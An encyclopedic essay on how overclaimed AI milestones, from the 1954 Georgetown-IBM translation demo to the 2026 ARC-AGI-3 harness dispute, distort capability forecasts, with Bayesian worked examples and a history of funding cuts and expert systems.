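# Overclaimed AI milestones and their effect on capability forecasts and safety timelines

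## What a milestone claim is and how forecasters use one

A milestone claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached a specific capability landmark, such as translating a language, beating a chess champion, passing for human in conversation or proving an open conjecture. Developers, companies and journalists have made such claims since the 1950s. Some were right, but others were overclaims, meaning they went beyond their evidence, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

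The definition depends on evidence rather than truth, since a company can announce an ability it has not shown and later work can prove the company right. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses the related word "hype" for any claim about an AI system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The support she requires includes reproducible research, results that hold outside the original experiment, and precise wording. Few announcements meet this standard on the day they appear, and many that fall short turn out to be correct.

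People use milestone claims to judge how fast AI is advancing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, advises governments to set concrete triggers for revisiting their plans, such as when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Officials can then act too early if they accept a false claim that a trigger has been met, or too late if they dismiss a true one.

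### Timelines and their targets

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability, usually expressed as a probability distribution over dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) based its timelines on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability (e.g., a 10% chance within ten years). The researchers who ran the survey fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. Newspapers normally report the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. In this survey, the main target had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

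The usual target in expert surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they ask about feasibility, not adoption. In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used a less demanding definition, a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) made that definition more demanding.

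Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116 instead of 2047. They could not explain the gap, which is puzzling because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that such definitions mainly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning, instead defines AGI as the capacity to learn any skill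 that a person can, as efficiently as a person does. Other researchers draw on human intelligence testing. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on one such measure and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical deficits in long-term memory.

One system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used rival families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on learning efficiency, psychological testing or levels of capability. Economic definitions required evidence about jobs, which the claim did not include. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally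 deserves little weight.

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A forecaster cannot check such a claim and can only decide how far to trust the speaker.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question, such as which test a system has to pass and by when. Forecasting platforms cannot score a question as vague as "when will AGI arrive?", so they substitute something observable. Sarma and colleagues note that the substitute is narrower than the original idea and therefore easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys.

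A precisely worded milestone may still not be observable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks an "Automated Coder", which exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. No company has to make that choice in public.

### From a test result to a new date

Someone tests an AI system, and someone, often the developer, describes the result. The press repeats the description. A forecaster then infers a general ability and changes a predicted date. The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates what can happen between the test and the forecast.

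The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system must play without instructions. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses (a harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory). The standard harness, which is the same for every model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with it, at a cost of $26,098. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, and Astra scored 99.9% with it, at a cost of $18,817.

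OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates leading systems. News outlets then compared that score with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness and the 99.9% did not, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains, while also correcting TNW's own earlier coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

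ARC Prize did not claim that the score showed general intelligence. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. But Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize described the model as a step change in capability. A forecaster who learned about the harness should still have updated on the result, but by less.

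The last step is to move the forecast date. Early in 2026, before Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Such a change need not come from announcements. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's model draws on measured time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. A series of measurements is harder to inflate than a headline, but someone still has to judge what software tasks imply about other work.

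There is pressure to exaggerate at nearly every stage, from funding to news coverage. Thais argues that funders expect fast returns, which rewards researchers for overstating the speed and novelty of their work, and that journalists often lack the training to correct them. The word "AI" adds to the problem because it covers very different systems. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter by a panel led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, borrows a comparison to a language whose only word for bicycles, trucks and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". With so broad a word, people can easily mistake a claim about one machine for a claim about all of them.

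The panel also surveyed AI researchers, and 79% of those who answered disagreed that public perception of AI matches reality. The panel took this as a sign that the public overrates AI. But only about a third of respondents chose to answer these questions, and researchers who thought the public underrates AI would also have disagreed.

### Three kinds of overclaim

Overclaims go wrong at different points on this route, and what a forecaster should do about one depends on where the fault lies.

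Sometimes the result is false. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems whose solutions were already in print. Sarma and colleagues recount how Moltbook drew wide attention early in 2026 as a social network for more than a million AI agents, until security researchers found that people were directing much of the activity. When a result turns out to be false, the forecaster should undo the whole update made in response to it. The exposure of a false claim is evidence only that nobody has shown the ability yet, not that it is impossible.

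Other results are true only under undisclosed or unusual conditions. Astra's 99.9% became an overclaim of this kind once people repeated it without mentioning the harness. TNW describes a more serious case from 2025, when critics accused Meta of publishing scores for its Llama 4 model that came from an internal version rather than the public one. Conditions were also unusual when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014 while posing as a 13-year-old boy, and when OpenAI's o3 model used an exceptional amount of computing to get its best score in December 2024.

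Test conditions can also make a system look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official harness. With settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern, and the foundation now reports scores from both harnesses. The official harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score is arguably more relevant to a forecaster estimating what people could do with a model in practice, because any developer can switch on the features behind it.

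Finally, a result can be true, with its conditions clearly stated, and still not show the ability that people infer from it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The systems had beaten human scores on particular question-answering benchmarks, and those scores typically came from online gig workers. Many of these tests contained statistical shortcuts, so a system could choose the right answer without the skill the benchmark was named for. Such tests lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure.

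Mitchell traces part of the problem to names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who labeled the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same exercise works for benchmarks. Readers told that a system "scored 90% on test G0034" would probably ask what the test contains, but they might not ask if told that it "beat humans at reading comprehension".

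### The first-step fallacy and the AI effect

The first-step fallacy is one way of reading too much into a true result. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, used it for treating success on a simple case as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell repeats an analogy by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress toward a moon landing. The simple case may require none of the ability that the hard cases demand. Dreyfus thought the missing ability was common sense, and that more work on problems that don't need it would never supply it.

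The label does not show whether a particular claim is wrong, though. Mitchell's examples of first-step talk include a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step toward general intelligence. Later progress has supported that description. Sarma and colleagues record that scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, rose from about 44% with GPT-3 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Mitchell also wrote that deep-learning systems often could not apply what they had learned to new situations, but five years later Astra was working out the rules of games it had never seen.

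GPT-3 differs from the monkey in the kind of evidence available. A forecaster can learn little from a single success about how much progress is still needed. A forecaster has better grounds for a prediction when one method keeps improving across many tasks as developers add computing power and data, as researchers have observed with language models. Even then, Sarma and colleagues caution that the link between measurable scores and general intelligence remains unclear.

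The opposite habit, known as the AI effect, is to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. A well-known version, often credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), writes that the field redrew the line between human and machine after programs won at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, similarly complains that the targets for AGI keep moving. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) relays his observation that GPT-4.5's passing a Turing test "barely made the news".

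Forecasters who follow the AI effect dismiss each success after the fact as mere computation, so no result ever changes their timelines. But it is sometimes reasonable to stop counting an achievement as a sign of general intelligence. People once thought that strong chess required general intelligence, and they learned from chess computers that it does not, so they had good reason to drop chess from the list.

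It is easier to tell moving the goalposts from a justified change of benchmark when people say in advance what a result would show. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games they solved, and after Astra's runs it reported that this expectation had been wrong. It had also announced beforehand what saturation would and would not show, which is a reason not to see the harder benchmarks it is now considering as moving the goalposts.

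### How far a claim should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an announcement is worth. Suppose that a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance of having some ability. If the system has the ability, an announcement follows 90% of the time. If it does not, an announcement appears anyway in 30% of cases, because of an error, an odd test setup or a generous reading of the result. The probability that the ability is real, given an announcement, is then:

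(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

In other words, among 1,000 such systems there would be 360 announcements, and only 90 of them would be true. Now suppose that developers and journalists are more careful, so that announcements appear in just 5% of the cases without the ability:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 67%

The announcement could be the same, word for word. Only the rate of false alarms has changed.

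Forecasters often measure how wrong they were by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the ability was real, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. The table gives the average score across all announcements for three ways of responding to them.

| Response to an announcement | False alarms in 30% of cases | False alarms in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it completely (100%) | 0.75 | 0.33 |
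| Ignore it (stay at 10%) | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Apply Bayes' rule (25% or 67%) | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Believing every claim is a poor policy in both columns. Ignoring every claim does little extra harm when false alarms are common, but it is the worst policy when they are rare. A skeptic who learned to ignore claims in a period of careless announcements would have had good results, and little warning when the habit stopped working.

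The false-alarm rate also differs by type of claim. A statement that AGI has arrived, with no definition of AGI, leaves much more room for error than a mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line.

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose the forecaster gives a larger milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if the ability is real, and a 20% chance if it is not. The combined forecast is 24% before the announcement. Afterward it is 30% in the careless setting and 47% in the careful one. Someone who treated the claim as certain would forecast 60% in both settings.

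Ten articles about one press release are a single piece of evidence, though they feel like more. If the forecaster in the careless setting counts a second article as a new announcement, their estimate rises from 25% to 50% without any new information.

The absence of an announcement is also evidence, but its strength depends on what developers choose to disclose. In the careless setting, it lowers the initial 10% probability to under 2%. But Sarma and colleagues point out that a capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it, and that the company may keep it there for some time for legal or strategic reasons. If developers announce only half of their real capabilities, the absence of an announcement lowers the 10% to about 7%.

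## Early demonstrations, chess predictions and the first funding cuts, 1954 to 1973

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On January 7, 1954, reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York watched a computer translate Russian sentences into English. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, considers the demonstration probably the most influential publicity that machine translation has ever received. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had approached IBM because he thought the field needed a practical experiment.

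The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. IBM put the number of sentences at more than 60, most of them about organic chemistry. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, plus numeric codes that determined which one the program printed and whether it changed the word order. For example, the stem "ugl-" could mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the next entry, and if that was the ending "-a", a code there made it print "angle".

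The team chose sentences that such simple rules could handle. They included no negatives or questions, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary stored whole verb forms such as "is determined", so the program never had to work out a verb's ending. The rules could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But about 20 sentences dealt with other topics, and the team wrote codes specifically to translate those. Reporters mostly quoted from this group, which included "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

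Dostert forecast that machines might translate in important fields of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years", and estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Yet he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the newspapers all reported how small the experiment was. Some of the exaggeration was probably their own. For example, only the New York Herald Tribune predicted that the machine would work out the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron" in a sentence about a pilot.

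The translations were real, and the overclaim was mainly in what people inferred from them. Because the test used so few words and sentence patterns, the team could make every translation read like natural English, and observers reasonably expected a bigger system to read at least as well. Other translation researchers were dismissive because they disliked research publicized through newspapers and suspected that the computer was retrieving whole sentences from memory.

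The publicity did not bring in money at once. Hutchins writes that Soviet researchers read about the demonstration and had their own prototype by early 1956. Georgetown received its first large grant that June, officially from the National Science Foundation but with money from the Central Intelligence Agency, and people at the time thought Soviet interest had prompted the grant. Georgetown's new team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

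### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the government agencies funding machine translation research were worried about its slow progress. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated ordinary scientific writing and none was likely to do so soon.

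The committee meant useful translation without human editing. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, it had to employ editors, and the edited text cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation. The committee also cited a reading test on physics documents, in which people who read raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

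ALPAC compared recent machine output with the sentences from the 1954 demonstration and found the older ones more readable. Hutchins (1996) objects that this compared general-purpose systems working on unprepared text with a demonstration system built for a fixed list of sentences. He is right, but the comparison also shows that the demonstration harmed the field by setting a standard no working system could meet.

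ALPAC was disappointed by the quality of machine translation, and it also found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanizing an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers. It said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation.

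Hutchins credits ALPAC with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but he shows that the cuts were more gradual than most accounts suggest. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown had no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Two others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. He thinks the government had spent closer to $12–13 million on this research than the $20 million usually quoted from the report.

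ALPAC still supported some research on computers and language, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics. He wanted large projects because work with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

### The perceptron

The perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple images, received similar publicity in 1958. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, demonstrated it on an IBM computer at a press conference held by the US Office of Naval Research. The next day, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" (*The machine that learned too early*, 2026).

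Like the press and the Navy, Rosenblatt (1958) exaggerated. He announced in his laboratory's magazine that there would soon be a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine he later built had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reports that funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing. But the proofs covered only simple networks, and the funding collapse was not evidence that neural networks would never see, talk or write, as much larger ones now do. The 1958 claims were still overclaims, because a machine that sorted simple patterns was no evidence that neural networks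 would gain these abilities.

### Chess and the dated forecasts

Early AI researchers took chess seriously because they believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could find these principles in chess and apply them elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who later recalled a faith that whoever understood great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". Feigenbaum and McCorduck also pointed out that many brilliant chess players are unremarkable at everything else, which was already easy to observe at the time.

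For people who believed that playing chess well required general intelligence, a forecast about chess was also a forecast about intelligence. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He added that machines that "think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. It took forty years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the reigning champion, and that machine had no general intelligence.

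Muehlhauser traced many forecasts from the period to their original texts. The table lists the main ones with dates, along with Dostert's.

| Year made | Forecaster | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Leon Dostert | Machine translation in important fields of several languages | 1957 to 1959 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer as world chess champion | By 1967 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989), if within 100 years |
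| 1962 | I. J. Good | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | A machine far better than the cleverest person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | A substantial solution to the problem of creating AI | Within a generation |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | The same machine as in Good's 1965 forecast | 1994, give or take 10 years |

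Minsky's 1967 statement is among the most confident. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1961, at age 33, he had written only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime (he died in 2016).

Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, stated his uncertainty more carefully than the others. In 1959 he estimated 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, on the condition that someone built such a machine within a century. He thought it "odds on" that someone would, which could mean a probability only a little over 50%. Quoting the 20 years without the condition makes him sound much surer than he was.

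His 1962 date depended on an analogy with animals. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, more money would produce the equivalent of a human baby, and a little more would produce a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design better machines. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. The argument fails if the step from lizard to baby needs new ideas as well as money.

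Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts describe somewhat different machines, but he was updating in the right direction.

### How much hype there really was

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people today often exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

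The context makes Simon's prediction more defensible on cost, but not much more on capability. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes him predicting, also in 1960, that it would be technically possible in much less than 25 years to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations." Simon also expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He may not have forecast HLMI as surveys now define it, but he was far too optimistic about what machines would be able to do.

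Muehlhauser has a stronger case with a quotation that Life magazine published in 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, the robot at the center of the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

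Minsky's actual views in 1970 are harder to establish. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, by which time the early optimism had failed. The 1967 statement is much safer to quote because Minsky wrote it himself.

The famous forecasts also came from a few unusually confident people. In the earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years, or after 2022 (percentages are rounded). The first group was wrong, and the last group's forecast has held up best.

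The survey shows that by 1972 most experts close to the field did not expect human-level machines soon. It came six years after the ALPAC report, so some respondents may have been more optimistic earlier, and it did not measure how confident they were.

### Dreyfus and the other skeptics

Some experts were skeptical earlier, though few of them published forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machine translation was "only mediocre" and that first-rate translation would require some grasp of meaning. He expected no spectacular results from neural networks for a decade or two. When asked what people would do if machines became smarter and tried to take over, he replied that this was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. He thus treated a long timeline as a reason not to worry yet about losing control of machines. But he also warned that technological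 forecasts are often too conservative, because people assume linear progress when it is exponential.

Pierce was another skeptic in 1961, three years before he became ALPAC's chairman. At a panel that year, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Because the optimists had never persuaded him, his committee's later verdict on machine translation was not simply the disappointment of a former believer.

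Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote about the first-step fallacy, published the most substantial early critique in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that work on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stagnated. The programs applied explicit rules to well-defined symbols, but people, he said, rely on abilities that such rules do not capture. A chess player notices the promising part of the board without checking every move, and a reader uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous word means. He thought that adding more rules would not supply these abilities.

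Historians disagree about how good this critique was. Some present Dreyfus as badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them until he read the report. He then judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered Dreyfus, and had often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser admits that he was reading with fifty years of hindsight.

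Dreyfus's wording caused some of the trouble. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. The broad claim was wrong, since ordinary digital computers now translate well and use context to resolve ambiguity. The narrower claim has held up well, because they do this with networks trained on huge amounts of data instead of handwritten rules. A forecaster who accepted the narrower claim in 1965 would have had good reason to reject Simon's dates, but no way to tell when a better method would arrive.

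Some skeptical arguments were much weaker. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicted with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, but he didn't explain why the same objection wouldn't apply to human brains. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the field at the time for under 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he could have come to share their optimism. He thinks that after more than 40 hours his views would have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

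### The Lighthill report and the causes of the cuts

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The council published his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1973. Lighthill presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but not of trying to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The usual account is that the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

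The council may have wanted this conclusion before Lighthill wrote the report. Haigh writes that it commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the leading British center for AI. *Brain boxes* (Royal Society, 2025) reports the historian Jon Agar's finding that the council strongly indicated to Lighthill what it expected. Lighthill also had his own reasons, and *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) traces his criticisms to a lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

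Overclaiming still mattered because it made AI easy to attack. Researchers had presented narrow results as progress toward general intelligence, and a critic could discredit the larger program by showing that the connection was weak. It is less clear whether the council would have kept funding Edinburgh if its researchers had promised less.

In the United States, much of the pressure came from a change in the law. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had funded AI generously, without requiring formal competition or specific deliverables. By 1973 Congress had barred it from funding research that was not directly related to military needs, a restriction usually called the Mansfield Amendment. Haigh attributes this to concern during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities. The rule applied to basic research in every field, including fields where researchers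 had delivered what they promised.

Haigh also doubts that AI as a whole declined in the 1970s. The main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership does not measure funding, and he accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, also remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", with money from government and industry holding up overall. Broken promises explain the machine translation cuts better than DARPA's, but the translation cuts were also largely due to ALPAC's finding that nobody needed more translation.

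The effect on forecasting seems to have lasted longer. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. One collection of 65 individual forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, although its compilers probably missed others. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to when it would match an estimate of the human brain's.

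## Expert systems, Deep Blue and Watson, 1980 to 2013

### R1 and the case for expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to problems in one narrow field. The rules have the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, selects which rule to apply next. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and asked the specialists about the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the method, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. He also cofounded three companies, according to Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

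The most famous expert system was R1, later called XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to process computer orders. Customers could choose from more than 400 components for one DEC machine, so nearly every order was different and many lacked a necessary part. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went. *The Formative Years* (1981), by R1's designer, John McDermott, reports that DEC tested the system in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists checked the output and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that DEC's staff did not normally work out.

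This was much better evidence than the 1954 translation demonstration, because McDermott's team had not picked the orders. DEC put R1 into regular use in January 1980. The usual figure for its savings is $40 million a year, which Muehlhauser quotes from Russell and Norvig's textbook as an estimate for 1986. Haigh attributes the figure to DEC and says it covered R1 and a related system. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives $25 million. R1 clearly saved DEC money, but the exact amount seems to depend on DEC's own claims, and DEC was moving into AI software itself.

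Other companies inferred that they could do the same. By McDermott's account, R1's success had depended heavily on choosing the right problem. His team nearly started with an older DEC product line that had over ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

He also underestimated how much work remained after the first demonstration. The prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, because the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He still met his deadline because the number of components was limited and DEC's specialists could explain each exception, two conditions that a developer could not count on in medicine or law.

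Stephen Polit, a DEC employee, warned in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over R1. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. Its engineers wanted machines that ran many logical inferences in parallel and based the software on Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the consequences.

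Other governments reacted to the plan long before it produced results. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future", and warned that Japan might otherwise take over computing as it had taken over television manufacturing. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, with government support. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain's Alvey program restored much of the AI funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report, and the European Commission set up the ESPRIT program.

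Fear of Japanese AI was only part of the reason for the public spending. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European delegations also concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organizing industrial research. Still, a forecast had led governments to spend more than any working system had. Waiting for evidence would have saved them money, but they would have fallen behind if Japan had succeeded.

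Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project ended in 1992. It had cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, recalled in a caption reproduced by San José State University that critics had once called it too reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

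Specialists judged the project more favorably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing hardware and software, and the large gains from running computations in parallel. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the aim had always been basic research for the international community and never industrial competitiveness. That may fairly describe what the engineers did, but it does not match what foreign governments thought they were competing against, and the project's original goals included abilities that no machine had in 1992.

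### The 1984 panel and the fall in funding

In 1984, with the boom still growing, the main American AI association held a panel on whether it would end badly. Its transcript, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, is often cited as the origin of the term "AI winter". But the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, said that "some" people already used it, so the panel made the term known and probably did not invent it. (He was the critic who had suggested renaming programs "G0034", and is not the John McDermott who designed R1.)

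Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every startup had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

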